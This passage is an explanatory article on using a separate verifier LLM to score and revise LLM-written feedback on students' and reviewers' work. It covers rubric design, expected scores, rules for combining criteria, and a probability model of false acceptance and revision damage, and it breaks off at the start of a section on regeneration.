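# Scoring and Revising LLM-Generated Feedback with a Separate Verifier Model

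## How the generate, score and revise loop works

A large language model (LLM) can write comments on a person's work, such as telling a student where a physics answer went wrong or telling a peer reviewer that a criticism is too vague for the author to act on. Some of these comments are wrong or useless. One way to catch them before anyone reads them is to add a second model. The first model, the generator, writes a comment, and the second, the verifier, scores it on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and specificity. If a score is too low, the generator rewrites the comment and the verifier scores it again. They repeat this until the scores are high enough or the system reaches a limit on the number of tries.

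### What a bad comment costs

People usually want feedback because they can't yet judge the work themselves, so they are badly placed to judge the feedback too. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as when GPT-4 told ten students who had correctly answered 0.3021 euros that the answer was 30 cents. Other comments were fluent but explained a concept wrongly, for example by confusing ordinal variables (whose values have an order, like school grades) with nominal ones (whose values have none, like eye colour). Herklotz and colleagues expected the fluent errors to do more damage because a first-semester student has little reason to doubt them, but they didn't measure what the students went on to learn.

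*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measured how an automatic grader's mistakes affected students' later answers. Students explained short Python programs in plain English, the grader marked their explanations, and a second set of questions then asked almost the same things. In interviews, students whose wrong answer was marked right had an estimated 28.8% chance of answering the later question correctly, compared with 40.3% when the wrong answer was marked wrong. In the survey version, the figures were 16.3% and 37.2%. Much of the harm came from students not noticing their mistakes. The screen showed model answers whatever the mark, but students who saw that they had passed tended to skim them or find a resemblance to their own wrong answer. The study had only 65 students, and it tested incorrect marks rather than incorrect written comments.

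Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied a case closer to LLM feedback by building a statistics chatbot and planting factual errors in its answers. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had a textbook and a search engine and could earn a small cash bonus for reporting problems. Learners who encountered the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

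Wrong feedback isn't always worse than none, though. In a 2025 trial reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to mathematics feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. The always-wrong group learned more than the group with no feedback, apparently because the learners noticed that something was off and spent longer on it. The half-wrong group had no significant advantage over no feedback. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether readers notice the errors. They have little reason to check comments that are mostly sound, so a verifier has to catch the occasional fluent error in such comments to be worth running.

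### The loop, step by step

The system starts with the person's work and the material needed to judge it. For the Munich exam, these inputs were the task, the student's solution, the correct answer and the scoring guidelines. The generator uses them to write a draft of the comment. The verifier gets the same inputs plus the draft and a rubric, a written set of criteria and score levels. It returns scores (numbers, yes/no answers or a single verdict, depending on the system) and usually a written critique of what is wrong with the draft.

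Ordinary code then compares the scores with the threshold a draft must reach to be sent, and counts the rounds to enforce an iteration cap.

```
draft = generator(task, work, reference)

for round in 1 .. cap:
    scores, critique = verifier(task, work, reference, rubric, draft)

    if every score >= threshold:
        return draft                      # accepted

    if round < cap:
        draft = generator(task, work, reference, draft, critique)   # revise

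return fallback                           # cap reached, nothing accepted
```

In the revising step, the generator gets its old draft back along with the critique. A system can instead regenerate, which means discarding the draft, including whatever was good in it, and writing a new one from the original inputs. Papers don't always distinguish revision from regeneration. *From First Draft to Final Insight* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "generation, evaluation, and regeneration", but the last step is a revision because the model gets its earlier comment back with suggestions. The system scores each comment and rewrites it only once, so it doesn't loop.

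The last line of the pseudocode also depends on a design choice. When the system runs out of rounds, it can send the best-scoring draft, send nothing, or pass the case to a person. *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance* (Bulut and Walsh, 2026) describes a system that checks feedback from a test of professional skills against six criteria and revises feedback that doesn't meet them. It approved 99.0% of 841 records within three rounds and sent the other 1.0% to human reviewers.

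### An invented example

A student has to name the forces acting on a ball after someone throws it straight up, ignoring air resistance. The student writes: "The ball still has the force of the throw in it. Gravity uses that force up, and at the top they are equal so it stops." The verifier scores the feedback on this answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The feedback needs at least a 4 on every criterion to pass, and the loop runs for at most three rounds.

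| Round | Draft comment | Accuracy | Clarity | Specificity | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Good start, but your account of the forces isn't quite right. Have another look at it." | 4 | 5 | 2 | Revise |
| 2 | "You wrote that gravity is zero at the top. In fact gravity pulls the ball down the whole way." | 2 | 5 | 5 | Revise |
| 3 | "You wrote that the ball 'still has the force of the throw in it'. Once it leaves the hand, nothing pushes it up. Gravity is the only force, even at the top. So why does the ball keep rising for a while?" | 5 | 4 | 5 | Accept |

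The first draft contains nothing false, but it gives the student nothing they can use. According to the critique, it should include the sentence that contains the mistake. The first revision is specific but wrongly says the student claimed that gravity vanishes, so the accuracy score falls from 4 to 2. After a second critique identifies the misquotation, the second revision quotes the student correctly and passes in the last available round.

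The revision fixed one quality but introduced a misquote, which made the draft fail the separate accuracy threshold. Its scores average exactly 4, so a system that required only an average of 4 would have sent it.

It also mattered that the verifier compared the quotation with what the student wrote. If it had skipped that check and given the misquoting draft a 4 for accuracy, the loop would have stopped and the student would have received a confident correction of something they never said. Passing a bad draft is called a false acceptance, and failing a good one is called a false rejection. If the verifier had given the third draft a 3 for clarity, the system would have reached its cap on rounds without approving a good comment. If any rounds had remained, it would have sent the comment back for a rewrite that might have made it worse.

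The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad drafts that the verifier passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good drafts that it fails. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) uses these names, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls them the false positive and false negative rates. A verifier can have high overall accuracy even when one of these rates is very high. If 90 drafts in 100 are good, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time but has a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

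*Verification Mirage* (2026) makes that verifier more plausible. In the study, models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a checking error were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The models mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. This result may not carry over to a separate verifier scoring feedback, because the task is different and these models were checking themselves.

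### Why people call it self-verification

The term "self-verification" is odd when a second model does the checking. The "self" is best read as the whole system, which checks its own output before releasing it, without a person or an outside test. Lu and colleagues use the term more strictly, only for a model judging its own solutions. They call it intra-family verification when the verifier is another model from the same line, such as a larger Llama checking a smaller one, and cross-family verification when the verifier is from a different line. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, writes "same-model self-verification", which would be redundant if everyone used the term strictly.

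In practice, the word covers three arrangements. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares all three on code and documents with planted errors.

Asking the model that wrote the draft to check it in the same conversation takes the least compute. The model still has the request and everything else that led to the draft in its context. Song's earlier work suggested that this biases a model towards defending what it wrote, although in the 2026 data the difference between checking in the same conversation and in a fresh session is not statistically significant.

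A fresh call to the same model leaves out the earlier conversation, so the verifier receives only what the system puts in the prompt. Cao and colleagues use this approach. Their three "agents" are all GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with different instructions. A "multi-agent" system may therefore contain only one model. Because the training and parameters are the same for each agent, many of the blind spots presumably are too.

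Using a different model changes those as well, and only this arrangement makes the verifier fully separate. Song cautions that even a model from another developer may share training data and make the same mistakes. Swapping the model also changes the verifier's capability, and comparisons often change what the verifier reads. In Song's experiment, the fresh-session reviewer never saw the original request, while some of the different-model reviewers did. Lu and colleagues found that cross-family verification helped most and self-verification least on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. This result may not carry over to feedback, which has no answer key to check against.

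### From Self-Refine to the evaluator-optimizer pattern

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known predecessor of this loop, used one model to write a draft, critique it and rewrite it, with a separate prompt for each step and no extra training. Each rewriting prompt included all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ended when the output met a condition set for the task, or after four iterations at most.

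Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, none of them feedback on a person's work, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models writing in one go. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On code optimisation, most of the gain came from the first revision, which raised the score from 22.0 to 27.0. The next two raised it to 27.9 and 28.8. The content of the critique mattered a great deal on some tasks. For reversing the sentiment of a text, specific critiques led to a score of 43.2, generic ones to 31.2, and rewriting with no critique to 0. The trade-off in the physics example also appeared when the model invented acronyms, where one quality could improve while another got worse. They therefore had the model score several aspects of each output and used the scores to choose among the outputs.

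Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own answers on 94% of problems. It had gotten about a quarter of the problems wrong, so if the 94% holds across the test set, it must have accepted at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. Gains rose above 5% when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Bad critiques also caused most of the failed refinements in code and mathematics. The critique proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of these failures and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model received a good critique but revised badly in only 6%.

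These were 2023 models, but the problem persists. *ATLAS* (2026) reran Self-Refine with a critic that could end the loop, and the critic accepted the first draft on most questions. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a different failure from later research, in which models sometimes keep a wrong answer even when the critic had access to the correct one. The 6% figure therefore probably understates the rewriting step's failures.

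In December 2024, Anthropic described the evaluator-optimizer pattern, a loop with separate roles for writing and evaluating. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), one of several recipes released alongside a longer article on AI agents (Willison, 2024), gives working code. One call writes a response, and another returns a critique and a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. Both calls use the same function, which has no option to choose a model, so the recipe as written uses one model in fresh calls. The code has no iteration cap and runs until the verdict is PASS. The example instructions allow a PASS only when the evaluator has no further suggestions, so an evaluator that always makes another suggestion would keep the loop running forever.

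Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) adds the missing stopping condition, a maximum number of iterations, and warns of expensive loops in which the evaluator keeps finding minor faults after quality has levelled off. It advises against the pattern when criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently. It is unclear whether the clarity and specificity of a comment are too subjective in this sense.

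According to the 2024 recipe, two signs that a task suits the loop are that responses get demonstrably better with feedback and that a model can supply meaningful feedback itself. For comments on people's work, the evidence therefore has to show whether the verifier's scores track the quality a competent human reader would see, and whether revising a comment to meet those scores makes it better for the person who receives it. Each question needs its own evidence, because an accurate verifier achieves little if the generator can't act on its critiques, and a draft can rise from 2 to 5 on a scale that measures the wrong thing. The 99.0% approval rate that Bulut and Walsh report comes from the system's own scoring, and a lenient verifier could produce the same number. Their tests with deliberately distorted feedback and with human experts are stronger evidence.

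## How a verifier turns criteria into a score

The rubric has to define which drafts deserve a 2 and which deserve a 5, because words like "accurate", "clear" and "specific" don't do this on their own. The designer also has to decide what the verifier reads, what kind of score it returns and how scores on separate criteria combine into one decision.

### Defining accuracy, clarity and specificity

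In *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) describe the purpose of feedback as closing the gap between a learner's current understanding and their goal. Effective feedback tells the learner what the goal is, how they are doing and what to do next. Praise rarely does any of this. Across the meta-analyses that Hattie and Timperley collected, praise had an average effect size of 0.14, compared with 1.10 for cues. A rubric that gives points for warmth can therefore raise a comment's score without making the comment more useful.

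In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, Shute (2008) defines specificity as the level of information in a feedback message. A specific comment discusses particular things the learner wrote or did, not only whether the answer is right. Hattie and Timperley conclude that telling learners they are wrong is of little use without information that helps them correct the mistake. Shute also complains that researchers use "specificity" loosely, so a rubric has to define it precisely. The levels below are one possible definition, with the physics answer about the thrown ball as the example.

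| Score | What the comment does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Would fit almost any answer to any task | "Good effort. Keep practising." |
| 2 | Names the topic of the problem but nothing the student wrote | "Your account of the forces isn't quite right." |
| 3 | Points to a particular statement without explaining the problem | "Look again at your first sentence." |
| 4 | Points to a statement and explains the problem, but gives no correction or next step | "You wrote that the ball 'still has the force of the throw in it'. That mixes up force and motion." |
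| 5 | Points to a statement, explains the problem and gives a correction or next step | "You wrote that the ball 'still has the force of the throw in it'. Once it leaves the hand, nothing pushes it up. So why does it keep rising?" |

The draft that misquoted the student still gets a 5 on this scale because the misquotation lowers its accuracy score instead. With separate scores, the generator can correct the quotation without changing the level of detail.

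Feedback that scores high on specificity doesn't always lead to more learning. Shute describes an experiment by Phye and Sanders in which students given specific feedback did better than those given general advice on the kinds of problem they had practised, but not significantly better on new kinds. Shute also suggests that strong students may do better with hints than with explicit corrections, so a rubric for advanced students might reasonably give its top score to feedback that asks a good question instead of correcting the error.

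Clarity means that the intended reader can follow the comment. Shute warns that many learners ignore feedback that is too long or complicated, but making a comment more specific tends to make it longer. In Cao and colleagues' study, comments averaged 78 words when GPT-4o had course slides but no feedback theory, and 174 words when the prompt added a framework based on Hattie and Timperley's work. Measuring length doesn't require a model, since a few lines of code can count words.

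Accuracy covers at least three things: whether the comment judges the work correctly, whether it describes the work faithfully, and whether its explanation of the subject is true. A comment can get one wrong and the others right. GPT-4 misjudged the work when it objected to 0.3021 euros in the Munich exam, the physics draft misdescribed the student's answer, and GPT-4 explained the subject incorrectly when it confused ordinal and nominal variables. Cao and colleagues' accuracy check tests whether the comment judges the student's response correctly. A comment that does so but gives a false explanation could pass, so a rubric should cover all three.

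### What the verifier has to read

A verifier can judge clarity mostly from the comment itself, although it helps to know who the reader is. "Ordinal variable" is clear to a statistician but may not be to a first-semester student. Judging specificity requires a little more context, because "Check the second step" is specific if the student's solution has numbered steps but useless otherwise.

Scoring accuracy requires the most information. The verifier needs the student's work to catch misquotations. Without a reference answer, it must solve the problem itself before judging the feedback, and it may make the same mistake as the generator. The student may also have used a different valid method or rounded differently from the reference answer, so the scoring guidelines should specify which differences matter.

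Results from other tasks fit this reasoning. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the average scores of six models with those of 12 graduate students, using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which requires no outside information, but only 0.565 for judging the truthfulness of answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the truthfulness items were hard to score because they lacked context and reference information. They didn't test whether adding references would help, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

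Peer reviews are harder to score because there is no answer key for whether a criticism is fair. The verifier can still check whether the paper contains what the reviewer says it does. So a rubric for review comments might cover only how faithful they are to the paper, while people judge the science.

### Pass/fail, scales and pairwise choice

The simplest score is a yes or no for each check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, recommends breaking vague scales into such checks. It reports that Mallinar and colleagues improved agreement between raters by replacing graded scales with detailed yes/no criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. For feedback, "Does the comment quote or describe something the student wrote?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How specific is the comment?"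 But a yes/no check gives a near miss the same score as a terrible draft. Adding up several checks restores some of the difference.

Cao and colleagues' rubric mixes true/false items for accuracy, yes/no items for components such as actionable advice, and a scale from 1 to 3 for qualities such as usability. GPT-4o matched the human coders on 98% of the judgements about actionable advice and 75% of those about usability. This suggests that a rubric should turn qualities into factual checks wherever possible, though the match on usability may be lower because usability is harder to judge, not because of the scale.

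A longer scale doesn't reliably give better scores. Li and colleagues had people and models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and agreement was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the differences come from the range of numbers and not from how many levels were available. The best range also depended on the task, with 0 to 10 doing best for open-ended chat answers and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found even less of a pattern. Each of the five ranges it tested was the best for at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

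A short scale with a written description of every level is therefore a reasonable default for feedback, mainly because people can write and check five descriptions more easily than a hundred. Changing the scale while keeping the threshold is a bigger practical risk, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to an 8 out of 10 if the model uses the scales differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, the smallest model's scores for chat answers on the three scales agreed at only 0.479 after conversion to a common range.

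Another option is pairwise choice, where the verifier reads two drafts and picks the better one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that a single model could rank AI systems with a reliability of up to 0.986 (1 is perfect) using pairwise choices. With rubric scores, the ceiling was between 0.600 and 0.798, no matter how many test items the model judged. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that pairwise choices were easier to manipulate. Adding features that a judge model favors but that don't improve the answer flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores.

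The results are compatible, because a ranking of systems averages over many items, while a feedback loop has to evaluate one draft at a time. Single comparisons can be very unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models gave pairs of responses average scores that were only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. The same models still picked a winner when asked to choose, but their choice often changed when the comparison was repeated. A revised comment is usually close to the draft it replaces, so comparing the two can be unstable in the same way. The generator also receives the verifier's critique, so it may add features that the verifier scores highly.

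Pairwise choice also doesn't show whether the better of two drafts is good enough to send, so it can't replace a threshold. It is more useful for picking the best of several rejected drafts when no revision rounds are left. The verifier should then compare each pair in both orders, because position can affect its choice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the response in the first position had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, which reached 25 points for one system.

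### The expected score

A printed score hides some of what the model computed. An LLM writes text in small units called tokens, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. When the verifier is about to print a score, it might give "4" a probability of 0.70 and "5" a probability of 0.20. The usual method prints the most probable score and discards the rest. The expected score instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

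```
E = Σ s · p(s)
```

Here, s is a possible score and p(s) is the probability the model assigns to it. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the system first rescales them if the model also gave some probability to tokens that aren't scores. In this invented example, the verifier scores four drafts from 1 to 5.

| Draft | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
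| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.1 |

For draft A, the sum is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.20 = 4.1. For draft B, it is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3. The verifier prints "4" for both, but B has the higher expected score. Draft C also gets a printed "4" and would pass a threshold of 4, but its expected score of 3.6 would fail. Switching to expected scores therefore changes which drafts the system accepts, so the designer has to set the threshold again.

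Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared expected scores with printed ones on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The expected score did better in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from pairs whose printed scores tied. With GPT-4o on a nine-point scale, 17% of pairs tied, and the expected score was 72% accurate on those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues also found that expected scores beat printed ones in most of their runs with small models, but neither study tested the methods on scoring feedback.

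Draft D has the same expected score as draft A, 4.1, but the model gave a 15% probability to a score of 1 or 2. Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse version that subtracts a penalty for scores below the average. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall, where scores above the average count as zero shortfall. It lowers draft A to about 3.7 and draft D to about 3.1. On their benchmarks, the risk-averse version was only slightly better than the plain expected score, for example 88.4% against 88.0% for GPT-4o. It may still suit scoring feedback for accuracy, because sending a false comment is usually worse than revising a true one.

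Writing a critique before the score could make the expected score less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that models became much more certain of one score after writing out their reasoning, which left less information in the probabilities. When the models scored answers, the expected score was more accurate without the reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. A designer who also needs a critique could ask for the score first or use a separate call for the critique, but should test both orders, because the effect varied between models and the study used models from 2024 and earlier.

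### Finer scores, repeated scoring and split criteria

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a complete verification method around the expected score. The tasks were agent tasks, such as repairing software or retrieving patient records, and none involved feedback on a person's work. An agent attempted each task several times, and the verifier had to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The final score of an attempt is:

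```
R = (1 / (C · K)) · Σ E(c, k)
```

E(c, k) is the expected score on criterion c in repetition k, and the sum runs over all C criteria and K repetitions. This gives three ways to use more computation to get a better score.

Finer scoring uses more score levels. The verifier used a 20-point scale with letters in place of numbers, so that each score would be a single token with its own probability. Repeated scoring means requesting the same score several times and averaging the results. Splitting criteria replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. For command-line agents, Kwok and colleagues replaced "Is this attempt correct?" with questions about whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right form and whether the logs contained errors.

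They tested each change on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. They measured how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 20 scoring tokens | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repetitions | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| From a single criterion to three together | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

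Each gain is modest, and even the best version ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly. Averaging K independent scores reduces random variation in proportion to 1/K, but it doesn't reduce consistent bias, such as a model's preference for its own writing. Using several models doesn't fully remove this bias either. Liu and colleagues found that the errors of six small judge models had an average correlation of 0.78, so most of them tended to be wrong about the same items.

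In one of Kwok and colleagues' examples, two attempts at speeding up a database query looked similar, but only one had properly checked that the faster query gave the same output. In 100 evaluations, the printed scores on a five-point scale tied 88 times and ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times. Expected scores on the same scale never tied, and they ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With 20 levels, they ranked it higher 77 times and lower 23 times. The finer scores were right far more often, but they also produced confident-looking wrong rankings, which the printed scores never did. A tie can be useful in a feedback loop, since it may mean that the verifier can't tell whether the revision helped.

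Comparing every pair of attempts takes many comparisons, so Kwok and colleagues also designed a tournament that needs fewer. It first compares each attempt with two others, then compares every attempt with the few that did best. With 20 attempts per task, it reached 67.1% accuracy using 9,630 comparisons in total, while comparing every pair reached 67.4% with 13,111. Picking an attempt at random would have given 52.6%.

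The full method raised success rates on all three benchmarks where it selected among agents' attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, it rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%. The method achieved about 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and about 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. On a medical records benchmark, the rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. In a separate test on pairs of robot videos, the method picked the video showing more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for printed scores from the same model.

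Some commercial models, including GPT-5.5, don't provide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write its reasoning, then gave that reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's token probabilities. This reached 80.1% accuracy in a single pass, compared with 74.9% for the scores GPT-5.5 wrote as text and 74.7% for Gemini alone. The same approach could work for feedback, with a strong model writing the critique and a model that provides token probabilities turning it into a score.

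However, a feedback loop may not produce the same gains, for three reasons. The benchmarks had hidden tests or other known outcomes to measure the verifier against, while people may disagree about whether a comment is clear. The verifier also read two attempts side by side before scoring each, whereas a feedback loop normally scores one draft against a fixed threshold. Finally, choosing the best of several attempts only requires the scores to be in the right order, but a threshold also requires them to be at the right level. If a verifier scored every draft one point too high, it would still rank them correctly, but the loop would send some bad drafts.

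Kwok and colleagues also scored agents' work after each step and found that scores tended to rise over time even in runs that failed. The rank correlation between score and time was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. Scores that keep rising during revision are therefore weak evidence that the work will end up good.

### Combining the criteria

Averaging worked for Kwok and colleagues because their criteria were all signs of whether the attempt had succeeded. Accuracy, clarity and specificity aren't interchangeable in this way, because clarity doesn't make up for telling a student something false.

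The main alternatives are a minimum rule, which requires every criterion to reach the threshold, and a veto rule, which rejects a draft that scores too low on one particular criterion but lets high scores on the others offset low ones. The table uses a threshold of 4 throughout, so the veto rule requires at least a 4 for accuracy and an average of at least 4 overall.

| Accuracy, clarity, specificity | Mean | Mean rule | Minimum rule | Accuracy veto |
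| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5, 5 | 4.0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5, 2, 5 | 4.0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5, 5, 3 | 4.3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Giving accuracy more weight in the average only partly prevents high scores on the other criteria from making up for a low accuracy score. If accuracy counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, feedback that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 on the others averages 3.5 and fails, but raising the accuracy score to 3 brings the average to 4, which passes.

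The minimum rule rejects more good drafts as the rubric grows. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails a good draft on each criterion 10% of the time, and these errors are independent. With three criteria, the draft has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of failing at least one. With 16 criteria, the chance is 81%. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower these figures, but a minimum rule with a long rubric will still send many good drafts back for unnecessary revision. A veto limits this problem by automatically rejecting drafts only for the most serious faults. DeanLLM, a verifier that scores LLM-written feedback on a 16-part rubric, vetoes drafts that contain hallucinations (invented statements).

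For most feedback, a veto on accuracy with a looser rule for the other criteria seems better. This combination lets through the second draft in the table, which is accurate but hard to understand. A designer who finds that unacceptable can also set a lower minimum score for the other criteria, such as a 3 on each.

### What goes back to the generator

When a draft fails, the system can return the scores, the critique or both. A specificity score of 2 alone identifies the quality to improve, but not which sentence to change or what is missing. An accuracy score of 2 alone is even less useful, because the generator presumably failed to detect the error when it wrote the draft. The generator may then change a correct statement and keep the false one. This is consistent with the Self-Refine experiments described earlier, in which specific critiques led to better rewrites than generic ones.

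Human learners show a similar pattern. Shute cites a summary by Wiliam in which students who received only comments made large gains, while those who received grades, with or without comments, made none. Students who received both probably looked at the grade and ignored the comments. The result for grades with comments may not apply to models, which don't have a student's reasons for caring about a grade. A generator can use the scores to identify which qualities are already good enough to leave alone.

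Cao and colleagues turn the rubric results into suggestions that go back to the generator with the first draft. Yes/no checks are easy to convert. If the answer to "Does the comment say what to do next?" is no, the suggestion is to add a next step. But a suggestion only helps if the generator can act on it. Their system picks the relevant course slides before writing and doesn't search again, so a low score for choosing the wrong slides can't lead to better ones.

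For the physics draft that misquotes the student, a useful critique would be: "The student did not write that gravity is zero at the top. The mistake is in the first sentence, 'The ball still has the force of the throw in it.' Quote that instead, and keep the explanation that gravity acts the whole way." This critique identifies the draft's false statement, gives evidence from the student's work, and specifies which part of the draft to keep. A person can also check it against the student's answer, which they couldn't do with a score of 2 alone.

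## Theory: what a verifier that makes mistakes can achieve

A detailed critique helps only if the draft needs revision. Simple probability shows how much harm false acceptances and false rejections do, and when a system would do better to send its first draft or write a new one.

### The four rates

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* treats every draft as either good or bad and models the loop with four rates, two for the verifier and two for the reviser. The values below are invented, and the rest of the section uses the same example.

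| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ0 | False acceptance | Chance that the verifier passes a bad draft | 0.4 |
| ρ1 | False rejection | Chance that the verifier fails a good draft | 0.2 |
| α | Repair rate | Chance that a revision makes a bad draft good | 0.3 |
| β | Damage rate | Chance that a revision makes a good draft bad | 0.2 |

Q, the share of drafts that are good, starts at 0.70. The verifier's discrimination, J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, is the pass rate for good drafts minus the pass rate for bad ones, which here is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that passes good and bad drafts equally often has a J of 0.

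Of 100 first drafts, 70 are good and 30 are bad. The verifier passes 56 good and 12 bad drafts, and it fails 14 good and 18 bad ones.

### Revising every draft

Suppose the system revises all 100 drafts whatever the verifier decides. Of the 70 good drafts, 56 stay good. Of the 30 bad ones, 9 become good. The good share falls from 0.70 to 0.65. In general:

```
Q' = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α
```

Subtracting Q from both sides gives the gain from one round, (1 − Q)α − Qβ. The first term is the repairs and the second is the damage. They cancel at the break-even point:

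```
b* = α / (α + β) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6
```

Revision helps when the good share is below 0.6 and hurts when it is above. Repeated revision moves the share towards 0.6. In this example, each round halves the distance to 0.6, so the share falls from 0.70 to 0.65, 0.625 and 0.6125, while a weaker generator that started at 0.40 would rise to 0.50 and then 0.55.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation and tests it by asking eight models the same questions again for five rounds, on eight datasets covering mathematics, code and general knowledge. The measured accuracy curves were close to those predicted from a single round, and changing the starting accuracy had little effect on the final level. The paper calls that level an upper bound, but by the same equation, accuracy that starts above it will fall.

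The break-even condition gets much harder to meet as the generator improves. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition as α > β · Q/(1 − Q), where α is the repair rate, β is the damage rate and Q is the share of first drafts that are good. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate if 75% of first drafts are good, and more than 19 times if 95% are. At 95%, no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above about 5%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect, because when most answers are already good, a small damage rate can cancel a much larger repair rate.

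Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich cites GPT-4's results on 200 arithmetic word problems, where one round of self-correction reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. The model could have damaged 8 right answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones. To measure α and β for feedback, someone has to judge the same comments before and after revision.

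### Revising only rejected drafts

Revising only the rejected drafts protects most good ones from damage. In the example, the verifier passes 56 of the 70 good drafts, so they are not revised. On average, 11.2 of the 14 good drafts it wrongly rejects stay good after revision, and 5.4 of the 18 bad drafts it rejects become good. This brings the total to 72.6 good drafts, raising the good share from 0.70 to 0.726.

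The reviser that previously did harm now helps somewhat, because the verifier has split the drafts into a rejected group below the 60% break-even point and an accepted group above it. Only 44% of the rejected drafts are good, compared with 82% of the accepted ones.

This sorting stops helping when the generator is very good. If 95 of 100 first drafts are good, the verifier rejects 19 good drafts and 3 bad ones. On average, revision then damages 3.8 of the good drafts and repairs 0.9 of the bad ones, so the good share falls from 0.95 to about 0.92.

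The 0.726 also depends on revision being no more likely to damage a wrongly rejected draft than any other good draft. This is doubtful for feedback, because a false rejection usually comes with a critique describing a fault the draft doesn't have. A generator that follows the critique will change something correct. In the example, revising rejected drafts is better than sending every first draft only if the damage rate among wrongly rejected drafts is below about 0.39.

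### Regenerating until a draft passes

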